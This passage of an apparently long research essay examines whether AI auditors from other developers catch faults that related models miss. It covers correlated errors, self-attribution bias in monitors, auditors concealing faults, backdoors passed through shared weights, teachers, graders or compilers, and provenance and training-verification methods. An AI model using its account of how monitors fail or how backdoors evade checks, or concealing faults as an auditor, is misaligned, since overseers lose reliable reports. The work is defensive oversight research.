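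Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two cases. One program from Virginia and one from California both failed on 325 cases, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent.

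The students made the same mistakes independently. For example, to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer measured an angle and forgot that it could be either 0 or 180 degrees. The program written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

Knight and Leveson tested only one small problem, and they concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. At least two of these 48 failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 such cases were predicted. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were especially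 hard or ambiguous.

Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed on an average of 387 of the million cases, while three programs voting together failed on an average of 131. More than two thirds of all possible groups of three never failed. So a second or third opinion can be well worth having even when the errors are correlated, meaning that they fall on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

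### Why separate auditors miss the same cases

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs written entirely separately can fail together. The same reasoning applies to auditors. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that an auditor, picked at random from some population of auditors, misses the fault in case *x*. Two auditors picked separately both miss it with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all cases, this gives:

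`P(both miss) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ`

If the auditors' misses were independent, the chance would be just the first term. A variance can't be negative, so the true chance is never lower than that. The two are equal only if every case that can come up is equally hard.

Suppose each auditor has a 10% chance of missing any of the easier faults, which make up nine in ten, and a 90% chance of missing any of the much harder remainder. The mean of θ is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, so if their misses were independent, two auditors would both miss a fault 3.2% of the time. They actually both miss it 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 9% of the time, so when one auditor misses a fault, the other has a 50% chance of missing it too.

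Each additional auditor helps less than the last. About 3.5% of the faults would get past all ten of ten auditors, and nearly all of those would be hard ones. If the auditors' mistakes were independent, fewer than one fault in 20 million would get past all ten.

None of this requires the auditors to have anything in common except that they find the same cases hard. But it does assume that both auditors come from the same population. If they come from two lineages, A and B, the formula becomes:

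`P(both miss) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB`

The covariance can be negative. Suppose each lineage still finds a tenth of the cases very hard, but the two tenths don't overlap. The joint miss rate is then 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 2.6%, which is lower than it would be if their misses were independent.

An auditor from another lineage is useful to the extent that different cases are hard for it. If a backdoor makes every model in one lineage ignore a certain phrase, cases containing that phrase are hard for those models but no harder than usual for auditors from other lineages. Sabotage that looks exactly like ordinary incompetence is hard for auditors from any lineage to detect.

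Companies could also make their auditors more alike by accident. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging separately written programs makes them more reliable but may make them less diverse. The same could happen if every company tuned its auditor on the same public collection of model organisms.

### How often language models err together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time. On another leaderboard the figures were 42% and 13%. After allowing for accuracy and other features, models from the same company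 agreed on their errors more often, by two to seven percentage points.

Errors also coincided more when both models were more accurate, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend in 130 models, each compared only with models of similar ability from other developers. Its measure subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone, so the trend isn't just the result of good models both being right. If the trend continues, auditors from other companies will become less useful as models improve. However, both sets of models date from 2025 or earlier, and they were tested on exam questions, which are very different from transcripts of a model trying to hide something.

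A study from November 2026 looked directly at the errors that two auditors would both let through. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models from five families judge whether statements were true. (A family is a series of related models, such as Qwen or Llama.) If two auditors wrongly accept false statements at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

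`P(both accept a false statement) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))`

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely changed the share of false statements that both models accepted, which was 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. These figures come from simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

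This follows from the formula. If two related auditors each miss 18% of faults and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, then 8.6% of faults get past both. Replacing one with an equally good unrelated auditor, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers that to 7.1%. But if the unrelated auditor misses 25% of faults, then 8.8% get past both, slightly more than with the related pair.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Each auditor judges a statement and its opposite, for instance that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both auditors accept both statements, they must share an error. The test can't catch two auditors that are consistently wrong, and a well-trained auditor rarely contradicts itself.

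### How many auditors a panel is worth

A company could use a whole panel of models instead of two. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

`n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)`

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this to nine leading models, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) makes a similar estimate for ten open ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) uses 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shops. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) uses a different calculation for the same purpose on 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

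| Panel | Judges | Worth in independent judges | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 2.2 | 0.39 on average |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 3.5 | 0.13 to 0.28 in different subsets |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 2.6 | 0.53 within families, 0.34 across |
| Bugaud | 17 | 2.9 | 0.67 within families, 0.53 across |

Even an unlimited number of judges with a correlation of 0.39 would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges in the first panel were wrong together on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

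These correlations don't show that the models inherited their errors from a common source, because hard questions alone can produce such correlations. In the example with nine easy cases and one hard one, the auditors share no ancestry, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.39. The difference between correlations within and across families is a better guide to what close ancestry adds. It is between 0.1 and 0.2 in the studies by Bugaud and by Gorbett and colleagues, and in *SynthAVE*. Close ancestry has a real effect, but most of the correlation remains when the models come from different families.

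Panels can still be useful, and the one in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members. Combining each family's answers into one vote also helps when one family dominates, as in Bugaud's panel, where five of the 17 models were versions of Qwen2.5-VL. On 2.5% of the questions in one test, the best model was mostly right but the majority was wrong. An ordinary weighted vote got none of these questions right, while voting by family got 26% of them right.

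A company could also choose auditors by how differently they behave rather than by their labels. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the answers of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much better two models' answers could be compressed together than separately, after allowing for length and the frequency of individual characters. On all ten tests, models whose answers had less in common by this measure chose the same wrong answer somewhat less often. Panels of five models chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other panels of similar ability. The gain is modest, but the method costs little to run and needs only the models' outputs.

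### People as auditors

Models learn largely from text that people wrote, and may have picked up human mistakes from it. So even human auditors, who share no weights with any model, may not be fully independent of the models they audit.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation was unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human crowd was also much more accurate, with an error score of 0.084, against 0.161 for the best of the three models.

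Before ChatGPT came out, the crowd already tended to err in the same direction as these models on the same topics. This fits the idea that the models inherited human biases, but the comparison covered only five topics, so the match could easily be a coincidence. The stronger result is that people's errors varied more from one person to the next, which supports having several people check a random sample of an audit, as Anthropic does.

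### Leniency towards one's own work

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output more highly than it deserves. Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour other models that make similar mistakes, so using a different model as judge may not remove the bias. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, getting 51% right to the small Qwen model's 41%. Goel and colleagues found the preference for similar models in all nine judges after allowing for accuracy.

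Part of the reason is that a judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer as correct in anyone's work, and related models tend to give the same wrong answers. Style also matters. In some experiments, replacing two words of a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to prefer that answer when it was wrong. Rewriting the rival answer in the judge's style made the bias worse, apparently because the judge then chose the answer it agreed with. Disguising who wrote a transcript therefore can't remove all the bias.

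A related problem is easier to avoid. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same actions both as the model's own work from earlier in the conversation and as actions presented by the user in a new conversation. Models tended to rate actions as safer and more correct when they were shown as the model's own. In one test, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code change that followed malicious instructions. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias.

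The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the action, and much weaker or absent for actions by other models or people. Telling a model that it had written something made little difference. (Mythos 5.1 was also only slightly more lenient towards transcripts labelled as Claude's.) An older model that reads its successor's transcripts in a new conversation should therefore avoid most of this effect, even if both models come from the same company. But a company that tests a monitor only on other models' work will overestimate how well the monitor checks its own work.

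### Review by another company's model

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the mixed pair's advantage may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a second lineage. A small Gemini model, from a third company, did no better than Opus 4.6 reviewing its own work. The records of the Opus reviews are also incomplete, and Song excluded one run because some of its findings might not have been genuine model output. The experiment does show that different models find different errors. The errors found by two sessions of the same model overlapped by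 52%, compared with 37–46% for sessions of different models.

Wang (2026) reports in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* that 10.3% of attacks on AI agents succeeded when another company's model audited the agent, compared with 4.5% when the agent audited itself. Wang attributes this to blind spots that the models share because companies train them for safety in similar ways.

This is weak evidence against outside auditors. Nearly all of the difference came from one agent, GPT-5.5, at 33.3% with an outside auditor and 0% without. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the reverse, at 0% with an outside auditor and 14.8% without. Shared blind spots can't fully explain the result, because they could make an outside auditor as bad as self-auditing but not worse. The outside auditor must also have missed things that GPT-5.5 detected in its own plans. The result does support the claim that switching to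 another company's model doesn't guarantee a better audit.

### Missing a fault and concealing it

Almost all of this evidence is about honest mistakes. The studies show that an outside auditor is often no better than an inside one at noticing faults, but they provide little evidence on whether it would conceal them, which is the sceptics' main worry. None of the studies planted a fault in one lineage and then compared how often auditors from inside and outside that lineage concealed it.

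Wheeler answered Knight and Leveson by arguing that two teams won't write the same elaborate backdoor by accident. This argument applies quite well to deliberate faults in AI models. Two companies' models may both fail to recognise a subtle bug, but they are very unlikely to have separately acquired a loyalty to the same person, unless one attacker compromised both. The argument does not extend to the auditor's skill, because an AI auditor has to notice that something is wrong, whereas Wheeler's second compiler only has to translate one program correctly.

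The chance that an auditor catches a fault is *d* × (1 − *q*), where *d* is the chance that it would find the fault if it weren't concealing it, and *q* is the chance that it would conceal it. Using an outside auditor mainly lowers *q*. Suppose a company's own predecessor model has a *d* of 80%, while an outside model, less familiar with the target, has a *d* of 60% and a *q* of 5%. The outside model catches 57% of faults. If the predecessor's *q* is 10%, it catches 72% and is the better choice. If faults pass easily from one model to its successor and the predecessor's *q* is 60%, it catches only 32%. A company that doesn't know which value of *q* is closer to the truth has a good reason to use both auditors.

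### What two models can share

The low *q* of an outside auditor depends on its really having a different ancestry, and two models can share ancestry in several ways.

| What the models share | What could be wrong with both |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | Any fault already in the weights, including a backdoor |
| Training data | Poisoned documents and common false beliefs |
| Outputs of the same teacher | The teacher's mistakes, habits and style, and possibly its hidden traits |
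| Graders | Whatever the grader rewards by mistake, and its standards of good behaviour |
| Methods of design and training | Similar gaps in skill, but not the same planted backdoor |

Shared weights are the most serious overlap between an auditor and the model it audits, because a fault in them is present in both models from the start, and subliminal learning is strongest between models that start out the same. Major companies usually avoid this by pretraining their own models. Shared data is much harder to avoid, since these companies all train on large parts of the public internet. An attacker who puts malicious text in popular code repositories, as Pliny did, could reach several companies' models at once.

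A shared teacher is easy to overlook. DeepSeek used R1 to train students based on both Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models. A company that picked one of each might think its two auditors were unrelated, even though both had learned to reason from R1. A shared grader is even harder to spot, because none of its text has to appear in either model's training data.

Similar methods are probably the least dangerous for deliberate faults, but they may explain some of the unintended mistakes that models share. Spiro suggests that similar fine-tuning, similar designs and shared web data all contribute to correlated errors. Changing the design alone may not help much. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that models built on Mamba, a quite different design, might not make errors more diverse.

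The tree below shows an invented case in which company B's model audits company A's.

```
                  Open model M
                 /            \
          weights              written answers
               /                \
    A1 (company A)          B1 (company B)
              |                  |
           grades             weights
              |                  |
    A2 (company A)          B2 (company B)
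      the target              the auditor
```

Suppose company A fine-tunes a model M into A1 and uses A1 to grade A2's answers during training, while company B trains B1 on answers that M wrote and then fine-tunes B1 into B2. M has influenced both A2 and B2, even though they have different names and developers and neither started from the other's weights. If M tends to excuse a certain kind of dishonesty, A1 may reward that dishonesty in A2, and B2 may learn to excuse it too, though the tendency could weaken or disappear at any step. A backdoor in M's weights would be less likely to reach both, because no weights pass from A1 to A2 or from M to B1.

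Family labels can also hide shared ancestry. Bugaud puts LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral and Mistral's Pixtral in separate families, although the first is built on a Mistral language model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated relationship between the models. A common ancestor would explain such close agreement, but someone choosing an auditor by company name would have no reason to suspect one.

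## The case for relying on records and repeated training

Nobody could tell from their names that A2 and B2 both descend partly from M, but a company with good records could look it up.

A more ambitious argument for keeping records is that a checkable history is better evidence than any auditor's opinion. An auditor has to be honest, skilled and independent of the target, and it is hard to be sure that a model is any of these. Checking a history mostly means repeating calculations and comparing numbers. A simple program can do the comparison, and it works just as well when the target is far more capable than every available auditor. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) argues that nobody can audit a model with a trillion weights by reading it, so the only audit left is to verify that the claimed inputs produce the claimed outputs.

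Repeated training could catch some of the backdoors that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved no practical number of queries can find. If a trainer departs from the declared procedure to insert a backdoor, anyone who repeats that step correctly will get different weights. This doesn't work for one of the researchers' constructions, in which the attacker follows the procedure exactly but hides the backdoor in the choice of "random" numbers, so the trainer shouldn't be the only one who chooses those numbers.

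### What the record must contain

Provenance records depend on hashes. A hash is a short number that a program calculates from a file, and in practice nobody can find two different files with the same hash. A company that publishes the hash of a dataset or checkpoint commits itself to one exact version without revealing it.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a training record should cover, including data, code, settings and machines. The table also includes two more entries that matter when earlier models help to make later ones.

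| Entry | What it should identify |
|---|---|
| Data | Every dataset and version, and how the trainer sampled from it |
| Code and settings | The training programs, learning rates and random seeds |
| Machines | The chips, drivers and software libraries |
| Checkpoints | The starting weights, saved snapshots and finished model |
| Earlier models | The exact checkpoint that wrote or graded each part of the data, with its instructions and the grades it gave |
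| Decisions | Failed audits, restarts and changes made during training |

The records should list grades separately because a grader can shape a model without writing any of its training text. They should also include decisions to retrain, since a clean audit is weaker evidence if the company retrained the model five times to get it.

Checking a single hash of a huge dataset requires the whole dataset. A Merkle tree avoids this. The company hashes each document, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. To show that a document was in a set of a billion, the company needs to reveal only that document and about 30 hashes.

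*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends putting the hashes of the training data in a public log before training starts, so that the company can't quietly change its account of the data later.

### Signatures and attestations

A hash doesn't show who vouches for a file. For that, the company adds a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A signed claim about how somebody made a file is called an attestation. Several schemes from ordinary software and digital media can be used for models:

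| Scheme | What it binds together |
|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | A signature and the exact files of a model |
| SLSA | A finished file and an account of how somebody built it |
| in-toto | Signed claims about each production step and the files that went in and came out |
| Sigstore | A signature, the signer's identity and an entry in a public log |
| C2PA | A file and claims about its origin and later changes, originally for photographs and video |

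Tan and colleagues propose using such claims to decide which models and datasets enter a company's training system. Software checks each one's signatures and scans its files, then allows it, blocks it or sets it aside for a person to examine. A company could use the same process to keep out all data written by a model under suspicion.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) combines several of these schemes into one chain. Its software hashes every file that enters a training stage and checks it against a public log. The stage runs inside a protected part of the processor, which isolates the program and can sign a statement identifying the software it is running. At the end, the software signs a record of the inputs, the process and the outputs. The record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so an auditor can follow the chain back from the finished model to the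 original data.

Atlas added less than 8% to training time in preliminary tests, which involved fine-tuning fairly small language models. Support for signed statements was still limited on the specialised chips that do most AI training. Atlas also relies on another trust anchor, the manufacturer of the protected processor.

A signature proves that the key holder made a claim, but the claim can still be false. If a company says it trained a model on a certain dataset, an auditor can check by repeating some of the training.

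### Repeating one step at a time

Proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and others introduced in 2021, was an early version of this idea. The trainer keeps intermediate checkpoints and the details of the training between them. An auditor picks a stretch of training, repeats it, and checks that the result is close to the next checkpoint. This can show that someone did the work of training the model, but a backdoor may change the weights so little that the result still passes the check.

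Proof-of-training-data, a method from 2023, uses changes in the weights and errors during training to detect undeclared data. It also uses the model's memory of its training examples to check whether the trainer left out data it claimed to use. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) say in *Pots* that the method fails to detect backdoors.

Seddik and colleagues propose checking single steps instead, a method they call Proof-of-Training-Steps. One step processes one batch of examples and adjusts the weights once. The check works as follows:

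1. The trainer and auditor start with the same checkpoint.
2. The trainer carries out one step, then hands over the new weights and the recipe, which includes the batch, settings and random seeds.
3. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the last layer or last few layers of the model.
4. The auditor measures the distance between its version of those layers and the trainer's, and rejects the step if the distance is larger than honest repetitions normally produce.

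The auditor can avoid most of the work of updating the earlier layers by leaving them unchanged. This doesn't affect the comparison for a single step, because the change to the last layers depends on the weights before the step, not on how the other layers change during it. Over several steps, the auditor's earlier layers fall out of date and the comparison gets worse.

The researchers tested this on four small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The attacker secretly replaced part of a batch with examples that taught the model to refuse harmless requests containing a trigger. In a Llama model, poisoning 10% of one batch made the attack work 56% of the time, and poisoning 25% made it work 88% of the time. Checking only the last layer revealed 10% poisoning in most of the models. In Llama, that check revealed poisoning only when it reached 50% of the batch, but the auditor could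 detect smaller amounts by also checking a few of the preceding layers. The check was sometimes three times as fast as the training step.

These results are promising for fine-tuning, but the method requires the trainer and auditor to have identical hardware, and the researchers did not try it on pretraining or reinforcement learning. They also didn't test an attacker who knows which layers the auditor will check. Such an attacker could update the last layers honestly and put the backdoor in the earlier ones. The auditor could respond by choosing the layers at random after the trainer has handed over the weights, though checking early layers takes more computation.

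An auditor can check a random sample of training steps rather than all of them. If it repeats 1% of the steps and recognises every dishonest step it checks, it has a 1% chance of catching a trainer who cheated in one step, a 63% chance if the trainer cheated in 100 steps (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a 99.3% chance if the trainer cheated in 500. Random checks are therefore likely to catch persistent tampering but will probably miss a backdoor that takes only a few steps to plant.

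### Proofs that keep the training secret

A company may not want an auditor to see its data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof would let the company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs.

Existing zero-knowledge proof systems are far too slow for a large training run. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that one system, VeriLoRA, takes about 250 seconds to prove a single fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion weights. An earlier estimate put the overhead for a whole run at around 500,000 times. These systems also prove a simplified version of the arithmetic rather than the calculation the chips performed.

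Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a cheaper design. The company would publish hashes of its data, starting weights and training plan before training, and hashes of intermediate results during it. The auditor's devices would record the traffic between the company's machines so that the company couldn't invent a training run. The auditor would then pick steps and individual numbers at random, and the company would prove that those numbers followed from the plan.

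Checking 4,605 numbers leaves about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of the numbers. But if only one number in 10,000 is wrong, the same check has about a 37% chance of finding an error.

They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, and that a proof of concept could be ready in about three years. Nobody has built it, and they list 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be proving the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to change the weights. They say this has never been done for even a million weights, which seems to conflict with their own description of VeriLoRA, unless they mean a proof of the chips' exact arithmetic.

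The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, where earlier models do much of their grading. Even if it works as planned, it would at first provide no evidence about one of the main ways a predecessor could corrupt its successor.

### Could Wheeler's test work on models?

In diverse double-compiling, the tester rebuilds a compiler by way of an unrelated one and checks whether the result matches the original file exactly. For a model, the closest equivalent to source code is its training data, training programs and settings. Whatever turns these into weights is the closest equivalent to the compiler, including the chips, the software libraries and arguably the earlier models that write and grade the data.

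One obstacle to repeating a training run exactly is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because the computer rounds 100.4 down each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Training involves enormous numbers of such sums, split across many chips, and the order often depends on which chip finishes first.

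A deeper obstacle is that a model has no source code that specifies its behaviour. Wheeler's second compilation works because a compiler's source code fixes its behaviour, so two untampered builds of it must produce the same output. Training code specifies how to adjust the weights, but not how the finished model should answer each question. Two sound training runs with different random seeds can produce models with different weights and answers. If each model then generated training data for another, we would have no reason to expect the two new models to match.

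### Progress on repeatable training

The arithmetic problem is well on the way to a solution. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a leading model whose developers built deterministic software for all stages of training, with what they call minimal loss of speed. They did this mainly for practical reasons, such as finding bugs. But the deterministic mode in PyTorch, a widely used training library, guarantees repeatable results only for one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026).

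Making training repeatable can slow parts of it. *DASH*, by Qiang, Chen and colleagues, reports that repeatability can reduce the speed of the backward pass for attention, a central part of most language models, by up to 37.9%. Its improved scheduling makes the repeatable pass up to 1.28 times as fast, so some of the slowdown comes from poor scheduling.

Unlike the methods above, the one in *OPEN-1B* (2026) lets an auditor use different chips from the trainer. The paper describes a small language model whose developers published all the pretraining data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can repeat any step of the pretraining on an ordinary computer, including a Mac or a PC without a special graphics chip, and should get exactly the same bits. Training took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as usual, so the developers could use only about a tenth as much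 data as a comparable open model, which did better on standard tests.

*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that greatly reduces that overhead. It relies on the fact that an exact sum doesn't depend on the order of addition. The method trains with 4-bit numbers, which are so short that ordinary hardware often adds their products without rounding. The software uses little computation to check whether a sum is guaranteed to be exact, and recalculates it exactly if not. For attention and some other operations, it uses exact calculation from the start.

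Researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps on AMD chips and on NVIDIA chips, and everything matched bit for bit. On the larger inputs they tested, the method that made the runs match slowed each step by 12–61% compared with ordinary 4-bit training, though it was still faster than their 16-bit version. Although the run was short compared with real pretraining, it shows that an auditor could repeat a company's training on another manufacturer's chips. A hidden fault in one manufacturer's hardware or software would then show up as a mismatch.

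### Comparing runs that don't match

An exact match would verify that the company followed its declared recipe. It wouldn't test the earlier models that wrote parts of that recipe, and an auditor without repeatable software can't expect an exact match. In both cases the auditor has to decide how much difference is normal.

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes how a customer who pays cloud companies to train a model can check for backdoors. The customer gives several companies the same checkpoint, data and instructions, and each trains for a limited number of steps. The customer then measures how differently each pair of resulting models behaves. A model with an inserted backdoor should differ more from the honest companies' models than those models differ from each other.

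In one test, eight of 16 companies inserted backdoors of different kinds, and the method identified 99.6% of the malicious ones. The researchers mainly used small image-recognition models, with some tests on language. They assumed that the malicious companies would not cooperate or choose the same backdoor. Comparing weights was less safe than comparing behaviour, because an attacker could train a backdoored model to have weights close to those of a clean one.

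The customer can save money by repeating only some of the training. In the paper's example with 45 stretches, having two extra companies each repeat the same five would add about 22% to the number of training steps. If an attacker could plant a lasting backdoor in a single stretch, the check would have only an 11% chance of covering that stretch.

A company worried about a predecessor model could train a second version of its successor, using an unrelated model to write and grade the data. Hidden traits seem to pass much less easily between unrelated models, so a bad trait found only in the original successor would suggest that the trait came from the predecessor. The two versions would also differ for harmless reasons, such as the skill and style of the models that taught them, so the company would need to repeat the training with several unrelated models to learn how much versions normally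 differ.

| Test | What the tester changes | What the tester compares | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | Chips and software | Weights, bit by bit | Faults in the declared data or code |
| Several trainers | The company doing the training | Distances between models | Changes within the normal variation |
| A different teacher | The model that writes and grades the data | Behaviour | Faults that the behavioural tests don't bring out |

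Changing the teacher comes closest to answering the sceptics, but it is a weaker test than Wheeler's. His test can detect a compiler's backdoor even if nobody knows the trigger, because the backdoor changes the file, whereas comparing models' behaviour will reveal a backdoor only if somebody happens to test the trigger. Changing the teacher would also be very expensive for a large model, although a company could try it first on a smaller one or on fine-tuning alone.

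### Testing ancestry without records

Sometimes the records are missing or wrong, as they were for some of the Pythia models. An auditor can then look for signs of ancestry in the models.

An auditor with access to the weights of two models of the same design can test whether they were trained independently. The units in a layer have no natural order, so if the models started from separate random weights, unit 17 in one has no special reason to resemble unit 17 in the other. The auditor measures how well units with the same number match, then repeats the measurement after each of 999 random shuffles of one model's units. If the models are independent, the original order has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the best match. A far better match in the original order suggests that the models share starting weights or that one descends from the other. Someone could shuffle the units to hide this,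 so the auditor may first have to pair them by what they do.

An auditor that can only query two models can look for signs that they are related by giving both the same unfinished texts and counting how often they choose the same next word. It would repeat the test with unrelated models as a baseline. The Google and Writer models that made almost exactly the same mistakes would be obvious ones to examine more closely.

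A model trained on another model's answers may also resemble it in this way, even if the two share no weights. The test on weights wouldn't detect that relationship, and both tests could easily miss a model that had only graded the target's answers. The tests are therefore better at disproving independence than at establishing it.

### A true record of bad data

The most serious objection is that a company can record everything correctly and still train a bad model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which is about proving that training took place as claimed, calls such verification "hollow" without credible claims about the data. Wheeler's test can't judge a compiler's source code either, but programmers can read that code. Nobody can read all of a large model's training data, and subliminal learning shows that reading it might not help. If a teacher model with a preference for owls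 generated lists of numbers to train a student model, a perfect record would confirm which lists were used but wouldn't reveal that they could pass on the preference.

Records can't replace judgement about the data, and a person or another system still has to audit the model. Records are most useful if an earlier model turns out to be compromised. A company with a full record can list every model that learned from that model's data or grades, and go back to the last checkpoint before its influence began. Without the record, the company would have to suspect every later model or hope that none was affected.

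### Steps that the record leaves out

A record can also be accurate but incomplete. After training, developers usually compile a model, translating it into a form that runs efficiently on a particular device. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor at this point. The backdoor worked every time its trigger appeared in the input and didn't otherwise change the model's answers. It wasn't in the data or the trained weights, so checking those wouldn't have revealed it, and retraining the model wouldn't have removed it.

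They conclude that provenance has to cover the whole process, including the compiler and hardware. This part of the problem is fairly close to Thompson's, and the older defences suit it better than they suit training. For example, an auditor can compile the same weights with an unrelated compiler and compare the two programs' answers, though the backdoor would show only on an input with the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have to search for the backdoor by examining the compiled program or rebuilding the compiler.

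A company could also omit an earlier model from its records, or name the wrong one. Repeating a training step wouldn't expose this, because the step gives the same result whichever model wrote the data. But an auditor with the original instructions and random seeds could rerun the named model and check whether it produces the recorded text or grades. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that most of the models tested gave identical results when rerun with the same type of chip, software, number format and division of work between chips.

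This may become practical for reinforcement learning too. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a run on a model with 1.7 billion weights in which the software that generated the model's attempts and the software that trained on them gave results that matched bit for bit.

### Access for outsiders

Almost all of these checks need material that companies keep private. Anyone can repeat the training of OPEN-1B because its developers published everything, but a large company often can't do the same even if it wants to. As Hatta points out, training data may contain personal information or copyrighted work that the company has no right to pass on.

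Storage is a smaller but real problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that one copy of a model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 GB, so keeping a copy for each of 100 steps takes 81 TB. A company would probably save only some checkpoints from a long run and recreate the others when an auditor asked for them.

Outside auditors could work on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, as financial auditors do. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet. Until they are, an outsider who reads a signed record has to take some of it on trust.

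A company could start with an older training run, whose secrets matter less to competitors. This would be especially useful if the company wanted the older model to audit newer ones, because outsiders could check part of that model's history instead of assuming the model is benign.
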